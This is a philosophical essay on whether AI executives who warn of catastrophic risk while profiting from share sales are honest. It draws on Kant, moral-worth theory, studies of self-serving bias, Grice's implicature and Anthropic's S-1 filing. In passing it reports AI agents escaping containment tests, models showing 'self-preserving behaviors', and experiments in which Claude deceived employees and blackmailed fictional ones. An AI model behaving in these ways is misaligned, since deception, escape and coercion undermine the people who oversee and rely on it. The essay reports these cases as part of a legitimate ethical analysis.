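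So Lind can show respect for honesty in what she says even if the share sale was why she chose to speak. But when an act is a duty and not just permissible, Herman held that duty must be the primary motive, though others may accompany it. Whether Lind earns credit for coming to the hearing at all therefore depends partly on whether she owed the committee a warning. An executive who knows of a grave danger that legislators can't discover for themselves presumably owes them one.

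But it is hard to say what makes a motive primary. *Kant on duty in the groundwork* describes an objection by the philosopher Noa Latham, who argues that nobody can make sense of an agent who has several motives but acts on only one of them. If both duty and money drew Lind to the hearing, for example, it is unclear what would make it true that she acted from duty. Latham concludes that readers should take the *Groundwork* literally and allow moral worth only where duty is the sole motive. That may be the right way to read Kant, but it makes moral worth useless for comparing executives, because Lind and Harker both fail the test, as does any columnist who exposes them partly because it is her job.

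### Which motive comes first

Kant returned to mixed motives in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He assumes that everyone, good or bad, feels the pull of the moral law and also wants to be happy. If having a moral incentive made someone good and having a selfish one made her bad, everyone would be both at once. He concludes that whether a person is good or bad depends on which incentive she makes the condition of following the other.

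Lind might follow either of these rules:

- I will warn people about dangers as long as it doesn't hurt my company.
- I will help my company as long as I give people the warnings I owe them.

Under either rule, Lind goes to the hearing in March and can look forward to June. Kant remarks that a person who merely behaves well and a person who is morally good may act in exactly the same way. But the first rule makes her loyalty to the truth conditional, while the second makes her interest in money conditional.

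Kant calls anyone who lives by the first rule evil, even someone whose testimony may save lives. He doesn't mean that she wants to do harm. *Kant on Evil* explains that he thinks putting self-love first is the default commitment of human beings in general. He also describes a lesser fault, *impurity*, which may be closer to what people suspect of AI executives. An impure person intends to do her duty but needs some further incentive before she acts. Lind would be impure in this sense if she had meant for two years to write to the committee but did so only when the share sale gave her a further reason.

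Selfish people may also adopt good rules. Kant mentions someone who makes a principle of truthfulness because it spares him the worry of keeping his lies consistent. A company's lawyers might advise truthfulness for the same reason. An executive who followed that advice for years would build an excellent record of truthful statements while caring only about avoiding trouble.

Such a person could easily admire herself for it. Kant thought that many people have a clear conscience only because they have been lucky, and that they never ask whether they would have behaved as badly as others under the same temptations. Lind stood to gain $20 million by speaking out, so she has had no temptation to keep quiet. She may be sure that she follows the second rule, but nothing in March has tested whether she does.

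In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that experience can never establish with certainty that anyone has acted purely from duty, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have been at work even when introspection finds none. An AI executive who assures the public that her motives for warning about risk are pure is therefore claiming more than she can know. But a critic who points out only that her motives *might* be impure is raising a suspicion that Kant applied to everyone, including the critic.

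### Caring about the people at risk

Many readers will find it odd that Lind's fear for other people should count for nothing, and some recent philosophers agree. *From duty for the right reasons* sets out the "Right Reasons View", according to which a person earns credit roughly to the extent that she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, even if she never thinks about duty.

Lind's warning is right presumably because a great many people might die and the legislators could do something about it. If she testifies for that reason, she earns credit. If she is moved only by the thought of her own death, she is responding to a very small part of what makes the warning right, since hers would be one death among billions. If she is moved only by the $20 million, she earns no credit, because the money is no part of what makes the warning right. The words "to the extent" leave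 room for partial credit, so Lind can deserve some praise if her motives are mixed.

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold views of this kind. Markovits argued in 2010 that an act has moral worth when the reasons that moved the agent coincide with the reasons that justify the act. Herman's complaint about the shopkeeper was largely that the desire for profit can't be relied on to produce fair dealing. Arpaly gives a different diagnosis in *Moral Worth* (2002). She asks readers to imagine that an invisible hand makes the profitable act the right one every time. The shopkeeper would be perfectly reliable, but it would be an accident that *he* did right, because nothing that makes fair prices right influenced him.

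Her example shows that moral credit and reliability don't always go together, and listeners may care more about reliability. If a law paid executives for every accurate warning and fined them heavily for every false or missing one, Harker would become an excellent source of information without becoming any more admirable. The committee could make use of his greed without judging his character. Mill would have approved of such a law, since he argues in *What Utilitarianism Is* that laws and social arrangements should bring each person's interest as close as possible to the interest of everyone.

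Arpaly also discusses Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who has no money at stake. She takes up good works after a love affair ends badly and makes her ill, then drops them as soon as she meets another man. She does good because it is good, but Arpaly thinks she is merely infatuated with morality, like someone in love with the idea of being in love. An executive could be similarly infatuated with being the responsible one in her industry. She might enjoy the solemn interviews and mean what she says in them, then lose interest when a more exciting product comes along. A critic who looked only at her shareholdings would miss this motive.

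Virtue ethicists would attribute this to a lack of settled character. Christian Miller's *Honesty* (2021) treats honesty as a lasting disposition not to intentionally distort the facts as one sees them. He also requires a good motive, such as concern for others or a sense of duty, so people who tell the truth only because it benefits them don't show the virtue. On this account, Harker's testimony doesn't express the virtue of honesty if he would have shaded his figure for a better price. Lind's testimony does if she reliably keeps to the facts out of respect for the legislators or concern for the people at risk, even though she also hopes for a good share price in June.

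Even if Harker's warning earns no moral credit, it doesn't follow that he was dishonest. A man who returns a lost wallet only for the reward shows no virtue, but he hasn't stolen the wallet.

### If the warning cost money

In March nobody can tell Lind from Harker by listening to them. A difference would appear if the money were on the other side. The *reversed-incentive test* is to imagine that the same warning, given on the same evidence, would cost the speaker money instead of earning it, and to consider whether she would still give it. (This differs from the test for a bullshitter, which changes the evidence and leaves the money alone.)

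In this simple model, an executive speaks when the amount she would give up to give the warning, plus whatever she gains by it, exceeds what it costs her. With no share sale, Lind still testifies, because she would give up $5 million and the hearing costs her $1 million. Harker doesn't, because he would give up only $200,000. If the warning also lowered the value of Lind's shares by $3 million, she would lose $4 million in total and still testify. If it lowered their value by $20 million, she wouldn't testify.

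Suppose the shares go on sale in June, the price soars, and by September the banks that buy these companies' agents are nervous. Every new warning now loses a contract, so Harker stops giving interviews. He still thinks the chance is one in ten, and he isn't lying by declining to repeat it. But the legislators relied on him to tell them about the danger, and they may take his silence to mean it has passed.

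A speaker who warns for gain may also be selective about which dangers to mention. A government that sends troops to stop a genocide only because it wants the country's oil does save lives, but people in a neighboring country without oil can't count on its help. Harker might likewise warn about extinction, which makes his agents sound powerful, and say little about agents that send payments to the wrong account. Shoker complained that talk of existential risk had displaced present safety problems. We would expect that from an industry of Harkers, but people who sincerely thought extinction much more important might talk the same way.

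The test applies equally to people who say there is nothing to fear. A fair-minded listener would want to know whether Nvidia's Huang would still call the warnings "made up" if calm customers bought fewer chips. A retired scientist with no shares may still depend on applause, and would have to ask himself whether he would say the same thing if his audience walked out. Failing the test wouldn't show that any of these people were wrong or insincere, just as it doesn't for Harker. It is also hard to say whether the heads of AI companies would pass. Amodei described his company's delays in November as costly, but he meant the cost of holding back models, not of speaking.

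Many people will think the reversed-incentive test is too strict, because hardly anyone would pass it if the penalty were large enough. A good surgeon may care deeply about her patients and still stop operating if the hospital starts charging her a million dollars a day. Kant quotes a member of the British Parliament who said that every man has his price, and adds that if this is true, nobody is good, a gloomy conclusion that would include the surgeon.

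The test may also change more than Lind's financial incentive. If a warning would bankrupt her company, she has to consider her employees' jobs as well as her own fortune. If she then kept silent, or passed her evidence privately to a regulator, she might be giving those jobs proper weight, so her choice wouldn't prove that she had been greedy in March.

A deeper objection is that what someone would have done in other circumstances doesn't change what moved her to act. Suppose a lifeguard swims out to save a stranger, but would have left him to drown if her own son had been in trouble further along the beach. She saved the stranger because he was drowning, and she deserves full credit for it. On Markovits's view, and arguably on Herman's, the same is true of Lind. If the danger to other people really moved her in March, she earned credit then, even if $20 million would have silenced her.

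This last objection succeeds as far as credit is concerned. What Lind would do if warning lost her money can be evidence of what moved her, since it would be odd for someone deeply concerned about mass death to fall silent over a trivial sum. But credit depends on her actual reasons. The legislators also want to know whether she will come back in September with bad news. For that, they need to know what she would do under other incentives, because her incentives may well be different by then.

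The surgeon's case calls for a more modest version of the test, which compares the loss an executive would accept in order to speak with the losses she is likely to face. She need not be willing to speak whatever the loss. Lind would accept a loss of $4 million, so she is dependable if a frank warning is likely to cost her $2 million, but not if it is likely to cost her $20 million. The comparison should also include her employees' jobs. Protecting them may be a better excuse for silence than Harker has, but the committee would still not get her warning.

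If giving the warning would hurt Lind too much, she might say nothing, or she might tell her nervous customers that the danger was exaggerated while still believing it is one in ten. Consequences bad enough to keep a decent person silent might not be bad enough to make her lie. So a listener should apply the test twice, once to whether Lind would speak at all and once to whether she would still say "one in ten" if she did.

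Observers at the hearing can't tell any of this from Lind's demeanor, and she may not know the answer herself. Mill thought motives matter mainly when they reveal a habitual disposition likely to produce useful or harmful acts, and he held that good actions are the best proof of good character in the long run. Lind's most informative actions would be those she takes after the shares are sold.

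## Can self-interest distort what executives believe?

Lind would still be sincere if the prospect of money had raised her estimate from one in fifty, which the evidence supported, to one in ten. The change might have taken two years, during which she hired bankers and gave forty speeches about the danger. It could have happened without her ever deciding to exaggerate, and she would still say one in ten in private.

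Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one wants. *Self-deception* is a narrower idea, and philosophers dispute nearly everything about it. At a minimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a self-deceived person holds a false belief against the evidence because of some motive or emotion, and may act as if she suspects the truth. A critic therefore can't refute a warning by calling the executive self-deceived, because the charge already assumes that the warning is false. Motivated reasoning is bad reasoning, but it can still reach a true conclusion, as when a juror convicts a guilty man because she dislikes his face.

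### How a belief drifts

If deceiving oneself worked like deceiving someone else, Lind would have to know the real figure in order to hide it from herself. Some philosophers accept this and divide the mind into a part that deceives and a part that is deceived. Alfred Mele, an American philosopher, thinks most cases can be explained without such a division. On his account, Lind can deceive herself without intending to. She does so if her wishes bias how she handles the evidence, the bias leads her to a false belief, and the evidence she already has counts against that belief. In response to critics, he added that she consciously accepts that there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that she mistakes her reasoning for a proper inquiry.

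Lind's bias can start with what she looks for. She might read every report of an AI agent escaping its controls but put off reading the reports of controls that held. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) tested something similar in *Strategically delusional*, where they paid some participants to convince others that they had done well on a test. People who expected to do the persuading were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could gather information about their performance, they also searched in a way that tended to bring good news.

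Lind may also be more lenient with evidence that supports what she wants to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Josh, who loves a particular gourmet chocolate and would hate to learn that its maker exploits farmers. He needs a lot of evidence to believe that it does, and very little to believe that it doesn't. But if he worked for a fair-trade organisation and would lose his credibility by eating the wrong chocolate, he would check more carefully, even though he would still want the maker to be innocent. Lind may likewise accept an alarming study after reading the summary, but ask three colleagues to look for mistakes in a reassuring one.

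William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar has to keep the true story and the false one apart, and may give himself away, while someone who believes his own pitch has nothing to hide. Critics reply that people are poor at spotting lies anyway, so a liar would gain little by fooling himself first. Whether or not the theory is right about evolution, it suggests that Lind will tend to believe whatever she has to argue in her forty speeches.

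### What happens when chance assigns the side

It is hard to show that a job changed someone's beliefs, because people choose jobs that suit what they already think. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people take opposite sides in a fictitious lawsuit and try to settle it. Each person also said privately what settlement would be fair and what a judge would award, and could earn money for accuracy. Some learned their side before reading the case materials, others only afterwards. Everyone read the same materials, but opponents disagreed more if they had known their sides from the start, so knowing which outcome to hope for had changed how they read. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), who compare experiments of this kind in *Self-Persuasion*,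 list a sample of 94 for this one and put the extra disagreement at about 1.1 standard deviations on fairness and 0.9 on the judge's award. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers usually vary, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.)

*Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997), a follow-up by the same team, reports that the bias also caused negotiations to break down. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found effects about half as large, at 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations, which is still a good deal of disagreement over the same documents. Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who gave a simulated injury case to 468 law students, report that earlier research had found the same self-serving judgments in practising lawyers.

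Auditors have a professional duty to resist this sort of influence. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five deliberately difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Half imagined that the company under examination had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor, a modest difference of about 0.37 of a standard deviation. But these auditors had strong reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

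An auditor might approve a client's accounts without believing them. Moore and colleagues therefore ran two laboratory experiments to separate what people say from what they think, each with 112 participants. Some played the buyer or the seller of a company, and others advised them as agents. After reporting to the buyer and seller, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. In the first experiment, the sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

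The way Moore and colleagues paid the agents made no detectable difference. Agents on a flat fee leaned towards their own side about as much as agents who earned more when their side got a better price. With only 56 agents divided among three pay schemes and two roles, the experiment could easily have missed an effect, and other work does find one. In a study by Chen and Gesche that Schwardmann and colleagues cite, a commission for recommending an asset made financial advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. Still, the flat-fee result is a reason for caution about judging executives by their shareholdings. Dunne gave her shares away years ago, but she still runs an AI company and spends her days making its case, and that alone could bias her judgment.

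Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the idea of von Hippel and Trivers directly in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of having placed in the top two of a group of four, and was paid for accuracy. The average estimate was 62.0 percent among people who expected to persuade interviewers and 57.8 percent among the others. The difference loses statistical significance if one participant, who estimated a 5 percent chance, is excluded. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8 percent against 54.4 percent. Across both experiments, the effect was 0.31 standard deviations.

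Confidence also raised the ratings that interviewers gave the persuaders, by about a third of a point for each extra percentage point of confidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele measured this effect by giving the persuaders feedback that was sometimes wrong by chance, which made some more confident than equally able people.

The debating competitions in *Self-Persuasion* come closest to Lind's situation, since debaters argue about public policy and badly want to win. The 473 participants were randomly assigned a side and had fifteen minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they gave factual claims that helped their side about 7 points more credence than their opponents did (0.26 standard deviations). They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. The researchers found little sign at that stage that debaters had changed how they would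 divide money between charities. Most of the gap remained after debaters spent an hour listening to the opposing case, and raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 didn't measurably shrink it. Experienced debaters were only about half as biased about the facts, but their confidence was as biased as anyone else's.

Not everyone would call this self-deception; Zhang and Rand (2025), for example, titled their paper *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the shift to the preparation time, when debaters thought up more arguments for their own side than for the other. A debater who weighs those arguments honestly but forgets why she has so many of them is mistaking a one-sided sample for a balanced one, rather than hiding from the truth. Either way, Lind would give the committee the wrong number, but the difference may affect how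 much blame she deserves.

### From debaters to chief executives

None of these people ran a company or was estimating the chance of a catastrophe that might kill them. Lind is at a disadvantage compared with them, partly because she has argued her position for years and for far more than €50. The answers to the debaters' factual questions could also be looked up the same day, while nobody can tell Lind next week whether one in ten was right. Schwardmann and colleagues also mention two studies from outside the laboratory in which people had much more at stake. In one, managers remembered past feedback on their performance in ways that kept them overconfident. In the other, squatters who received legal title to their land more or less by luck came to view markets more favourably.

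An executive also has advantages, since she can take months over a question and employ experts who contradict her. The effects among debaters averaged only about a fifth of those in the earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because those studies used unusually divisive topics or because journals are more likely to publish striking results. A critic who applies the laboratory figures to executives is probably overestimating the bias.

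The gap between opposing debaters, roughly 52 versus 59 percent, amounts to an increase of about a third in the odds. The same increase would take an estimate of 10 percent to about 13. For Lind's estimate to go from 2 to 10 percent, the odds would have to rise more than fivefold. Fifteen minutes of preparation doesn't produce a shift that large, and the experiments can't show whether small shifts add up over the years or level off. So they make it plausible that Lind's estimate has drifted, but they don't support the view that self-interest could have produced an executive's fear out of nothing.

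### Which way would the money push?

The negotiators and debaters each argued for one side, but an AI executive has to win over investors, customers, regulators and recruits, who want to hear different things.

If the critics are right that fear impresses investors, Lind has a motive to believe in the danger. This would be odd wishful thinking, since she presumably doesn't want the disaster to happen. Philosophers call this *twisted* self-deception, and their usual example is a jealous husband who convinces himself on scant evidence that his wife is having an affair. Dana Nelkin, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, explains such cases by distinguishing wanting to believe something from wanting it to be true. A nervous traveller may want to believe she left the stove on, so that she will go back and check, while hoping it is off. Lind could want to believe in the danger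 because conviction makes her a better speaker, while hoping she is wrong.

In that case, we would expect her estimate to rise when she is trying to attract investors. We would also expect her to worry most about the dangers that make her systems look impressive, whereas Harker would only talk about such dangers most. She would also be slow to accept evidence that her systems are weaker than she thought.

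Her other interests give her reasons to worry less. Banks don't want to buy AI agents from someone who thinks the agents may turn against their owners. If she believed a product was dangerous and sold it anyway, an injured customer's lawyers could use that belief against her. She needs regulators to let her continue, and she also has to justify continuing to herself. She will find it easier to approve the next model if she thinks the last one was fine. Most people would also prefer not to believe that they are risking everyone's life.

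An executive under this influence would make excuses for accidents involving her company's agents. Her estimate of the risk would fall as sales grew, and it would be lower than the estimates of equally informed people with nothing to sell. Employees might raise their estimates after leaving, once they no longer had to defend the company. Coxon's resignation is only weak evidence of this, because the most worried employees are also the most likely to leave, and Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 percent while still working at Anthropic. But if executives profit from being calm about the risk, their public warnings are too mild, and critics who say self-interest leads them to exaggerate are wrong about the direction of the bias.

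Believing that AI is very dangerous and that she is the right person to build it would suit Lind better than either alarm or calm. This belief gives legislators a reason to listen to her and customers a reason to prefer her agents to Castell's. It also gives recruits a mission and lets Lind keep her job with a good conscience. If people tend to come to believe what they have to argue, someone who addresses all these audiences in a week could easily adopt this view. Amodei's accusers attributed roughly this belief to him in 2025, and he called the accusation a lie.

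Suppose Lind thinks her company and Castell's are equally likely to build the first superhuman system. She puts the chance of disaster at 4 percent if hers does and 16 percent if his does, which averages to the 10 percent she gives the committee. If an impartial expert would say 16 percent for either company, Lind's faith in herself has made her warning too mild. If the expert would say 10 percent for both, her 10 percent figure is right, but she still has a bad reason to race Castell, because she thinks winning would cut the danger from 16 percent to 4.

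This kind of bias would therefore be hard to find in the number that journalists quote, but it should show in comparisons. Lind would judge a rival's system more dangerous than her own even if both had the same test results, and she would tend to think whatever safeguards she had already installed were about enough. Researchers could check for this by giving executives safety reports with the companies' names removed.

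Of the three tendencies, this seems the most likely in someone who sells AI and warns about it, though the argument rests on what executives have to say all day, not on experiments with them. Even if executives did hold the belief, that wouldn't prove they were biased, because some companies may really be safer than others. People who already thought AI was dangerous but manageable are also the most likely to start a company to manage it, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015, partly out of such fears. An executive who feared AI before she had anything to sell is like the negotiators who read the case before they learned their side, because her shares can't have affected how she first read the evidence. They may still have affected how she has read all the evidence since.

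Self-interest can just as easily distort the beliefs of people who dismiss the danger, whether they sell chips, as Nvidia does, or own no shares at all. A professor who has spent ten years calling AI overrated would hurt his reputation by changing his mind, so he will probably ask for a lot of evidence first.

### Is a self-deceived executive to blame?

The legislators can't repeat Lind's research, so they take her "one in ten" as the finding of a well-informed person who looked into the matter, and they may base a law on it. If the figure really came from forty speeches and a share sale, she has sincerely told them what she believes but very little about AI. A pharmacist who honestly reports a half-remembered dose fails the patient in the same way. Williams made Accuracy, or care that one's beliefs are true, a part of truthfulness alongside Sincerity because people who rely on a speaker's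 word rely on both.

Whether people can blame an executive for deceiving herself depends partly on how much control she had. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that self-deceivers are rarely aware of their bias at the time, so they cannot curb it. Mele thinks people can recognise and resist many biases, especially about things they consider important. The agents who advised buyers and sellers give some support to Levy's view. They knew their role had influenced them and could earn money by correcting for it, but they still corrected far too little.

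But Lind can correct her belief by means other than introspection. She could ask people with no stake in the sale for their estimates before she announces hers. She could also write down in January what evidence would change her mind, and show the note to her critics in June. Annette Barnes, another philosopher who has written on self-deception, holds that we can criticise people for failing to take such steps, and for lacking courage when they had little to lose by showing it. Elizabeth Linehan argued in 1982 that the duty to scrutinise a belief grows with the harm that acting on it might do to others. By that standard, a person who builds something she thinks might kill most of humanity has about as heavy a duty as anyone.

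If Lind took these precautions and her estimate drifted anyway, it would be harsh to blame her. If she took none, she was negligent, and the committee could fairly say so without calling her a liar. The same goes for an executive who has convinced himself that his agents are harmless. Linehan's rule arguably requires more of him, because if he is wrong, people may die, and they would have been safer had he checked.

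## When is a true warning still misleading?

Lind can mislead the committee even if her estimate is careful and everything she says is true. Suppose her engineers ran forty containment tests last year, and an AI agent escaped in six of them. She wants the legislators to pass a law, so she describes the six escapes in detail. When she meets a bank that may buy her agents, she talks about the thirty-four tests in which the controls held. The legislators conclude that agents escape almost whenever they try, and the bankers conclude that they almost never do. Both groups would have been better informed if she had given them both numbers.

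Selective omission is the easiest way for a motive to damage candor, because the speaker doesn't have to lie or talk herself into anything. Lind knows hundreds of true things about her agents and has twenty minutes, so she must leave most of them out, and it is easy to leave out the ones that don't help her case.

### What true words suggest

The British philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer things a speaker never said. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The letter says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. Readers will conclude that the pupil is bad at philosophy, because they assume that the teacher is trying to be helpful and knows how good the pupil is, so the teacher must have a reason for not mentioning it. Grice called a suggestion of this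 kind an *implicature*.

Implicatures depend on what the listener wanted to know. If a legislator asks Lind whether her agents have ever escaped from a test, and she replies that they passed every test the law requires, he will gather that none has escaped. He would infer nothing about escapes from the same reply if he had asked whether she complies with the law. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. Lind could add "though one did get out in February" to her reply, but adding it to "No agent of ours has ever escaped" would be a contradiction.

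The philosopher of language Jennifer Saul examines a similar contrast in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). A liar says something she believes is false, while someone who merely misleads says something true and relies on the listener to draw a false conclusion. Saul doubts the common view that misleading is less wrong than lying. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill a guest with a peanut allergy assures her that he put no peanuts in the meal. This is true, because he used peanut oil instead. It would be absurd to give him credit for choosing his words carefully. Saul allows some exceptions, such as courtrooms, where lawyers are responsible for asking follow-up questions. Legislators can ask them too, if they know enough to think of them, but people reading an essay or a prospectus can't.

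Leaving something out isn't always misleading, though. In 1791 Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied Kant's ethics, wrote to him in despair. She had told the man she loved something she had long kept from him, and his love had cooled. Kant answered in 1792 that nobody can expect complete openness, because everyone fears losing the respect of others. He distinguished *reticence*, which is telling the truth but not all of it, from *insincerity*, which is saying what one knows to be false. He considered reticence a limitation of human nature, but he condemned insincerity even when it does no harm.

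A speaker can exploit this distinction, as Kant did. In 1794 the king of Prussia ordered him to stop writing about religion, and Kant promised to obey "as Your Majesty's most loyal subject". After the king died, Kant published on religion again, explaining that he had chosen the phrase so that his promise would last only as long as the king. By the standard of his letter to Herbert, he had said nothing false. But the king presumably thought the promise was permanent, and Kant had chosen his words knowing that.

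Whether Lind may withhold something therefore depends on what the legislators will believe if she does. She can refuse to name her customers, because nobody will conclude that she has none. She can also tell the committee that she won't explain how an agent might help someone make a biological weapon, because a speaker rarely misleads people when she says she is withholding something. When Anthropic declined to answer the columnist Michael Hiltzik's questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it cited the "quiet period" that regulators impose before a share sale, so his readers at least knew that they were missing the answers.

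A speaker's silence is deceptive when listeners would expect her to mention something if it existed, and she can see that they will therefore take her silence to mean it doesn't. Lind's silence about the February escape is a clear case. Legislators who hear her talk for twenty minutes about what AI agents *might* do will assume that hers haven't done it yet.

Other people can also make a true warning misleading by quoting only part of it. When Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 percent, he stressed that the risk from current models remained low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His concern was superintelligence. A headline that gave only the percentage could make readers afraid of the chatbot on their phones, but the headline writer would be at fault, not Hubinger.

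### Does talk of extinction play down other harms?

Shoker, Seymour and Marx complain about an omission on a much larger scale. Executives talk about extinction, they say, while the harm that AI is already doing gets too little attention. Hiltzik's column on the subject carries the further charge that AI's promoters hope for this result. (Nvidia's Huang also calls the fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, and adds that if the labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".)

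An executive who warns about one risk may suggest that others are minor without saying so. The warning doesn't deny the other risks, just as a cardiologist who lectures on heart attacks isn't saying that cancer is harmless. But listeners can still draw that conclusion from what is left out. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil seeking a philosophy job and mentions only his good English and regular attendance. The teacher never denies that the pupil is good at philosophy, but readers infer that he isn't.

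Whether a true warning misleads depends partly on what the listener asked. If a legislator asks Lind whether AI could kill everyone, she can answer without implying anything about payments that go to the wrong account. If he asks what dangers her products pose and she talks only about extinction, he will reasonably assume that she has named the dangers most worth his time. The charge of distraction is therefore fair against only some warnings, and critics would have to say which ones they mean.

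It is harder to judge executives who choose their own subject. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said he would discuss the risks of "powerful AI", which he defined as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. A reader who sees that definition has no reason to expect a survey of what chatbots do today. Amodei does mention one present harm, accusing some AI companies of "disturbing negligence towards the sexualization of children in today's models". He uses it as evidence that those companies won't deal with bigger dangers either, and it is the kind of harm Anthropic risks least by mentioning, since he attributes it to competitors. But he also describes experiments in which his own company's model, Claude, deceived Anthropic employees and blackmailed fictional ones, which he would have left out if he had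 selected his facts only to flatter his company.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction draws people's attention away from present harms, which could happen even if no executive suggests that those harms matter less. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

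Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a limited amount of worry. But a reader can worry about a second thing with almost no effort, while a legislature with time for six hearings has to choose among subjects, and so does an editor with one front page. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study legislatures or newsrooms. Shoker's claim was about what the policy debate leaves out, so it could be right even though the public isn't distracted. To find out, somebody would have to count hearings, bills and articles on present harms before and after the big warnings.

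### What Anthropic told investors

Selection is easiest to see when the same people describe the same danger to two audiences. After Coxon resigned in September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would describe the end of civilisation to people buying shares. Anthropic published its description on 26 October in its *S-1*, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public.

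*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News, quotes Anthropic's main warning that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if they "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". Hiltzik found a similar sentence about risks "to society" elsewhere in the document, along with a statement that Anthropic tries to reduce them but can give "no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

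Many journalists were astonished by the risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called them the "wildest IPO risk factors in history" and the filing "unusually candid". Reuters, which had seen a draft in September, described the sentence on existential risk as "an extraordinary warning" in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, published by The Straits Times.

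Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, read the same document and came to nearly the opposite view. He thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Both judgments can be right. Mills compared the S-1 with what other companies tell investors, and by that standard it is startling. Mowshowitz compared it with what he knows of Anthropic and of the danger. A better way to judge a warning's candor is to compare it with what the speaker says elsewhere, because a company can be franker than any other in the market and still withhold something its chief executive believes.

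### Beside the essays

In January Amodei wrote that he wanted to "jolt people awake". He explained how an AI system might come to "exterminate humanity", for instance by concluding that people deserve it for eating animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. In the passages of the S-1 that reporters quoted, Anthropic used technical language, writing that systems might show "self-preserving behaviors" and "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". An investor could read those words without thinking that people might die.

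Mowshowitz's point about grammar needs a small correction. The main verb in the sentence about existential risk is active, because the systems "pose" the risks. But Anthropic doesn't say whose systems they are, and it uses the passive for everything that might go wrong ("misused", "weaponized", "allowed to operate"), so the sentence doesn't identify who would do these things. Anthropic is more willing to write in the first person about lesser dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage that begins "our models write a large and growing share of our code" and then warns that misbehaving models could undermine the company's safety research. Anthropic also uses "we" when it writes about remedies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes its statement on AI's economic effects, "We are committed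 to studying this disruption".

Still, the contrast with the essays is weaker than it first looks. Amodei's sentences about extermination are also about "AI models" in general, and comparing the most frightening lines of the January essay with the dullest lines of the S-1 would be selective too. Amodei wrote in January that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", that he didn't think disaster was probable from first principles, and that "our odds are good" if people act decisively.

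The largest gap is in how likely the company's own leaders think a catastrophe is. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1 concern about existential risk "within our organization", then cites Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent from his public remarks. Neither she nor the other reporters quote any such figure from the S-1.

"Within our organization" is true, but it suggests less than Anthropic could have said. Grice would say that listeners assume a speaker gives as much information as the occasion calls for. An investor who knew nothing else about Anthropic might therefore picture a few worried researchers, when the worried people include the chief executive and the head of alignment science. The phrase probably didn't mislead many people, since few investors can have known so little after the September headlines, but Anthropic still left investors to get the number from the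 newspapers.

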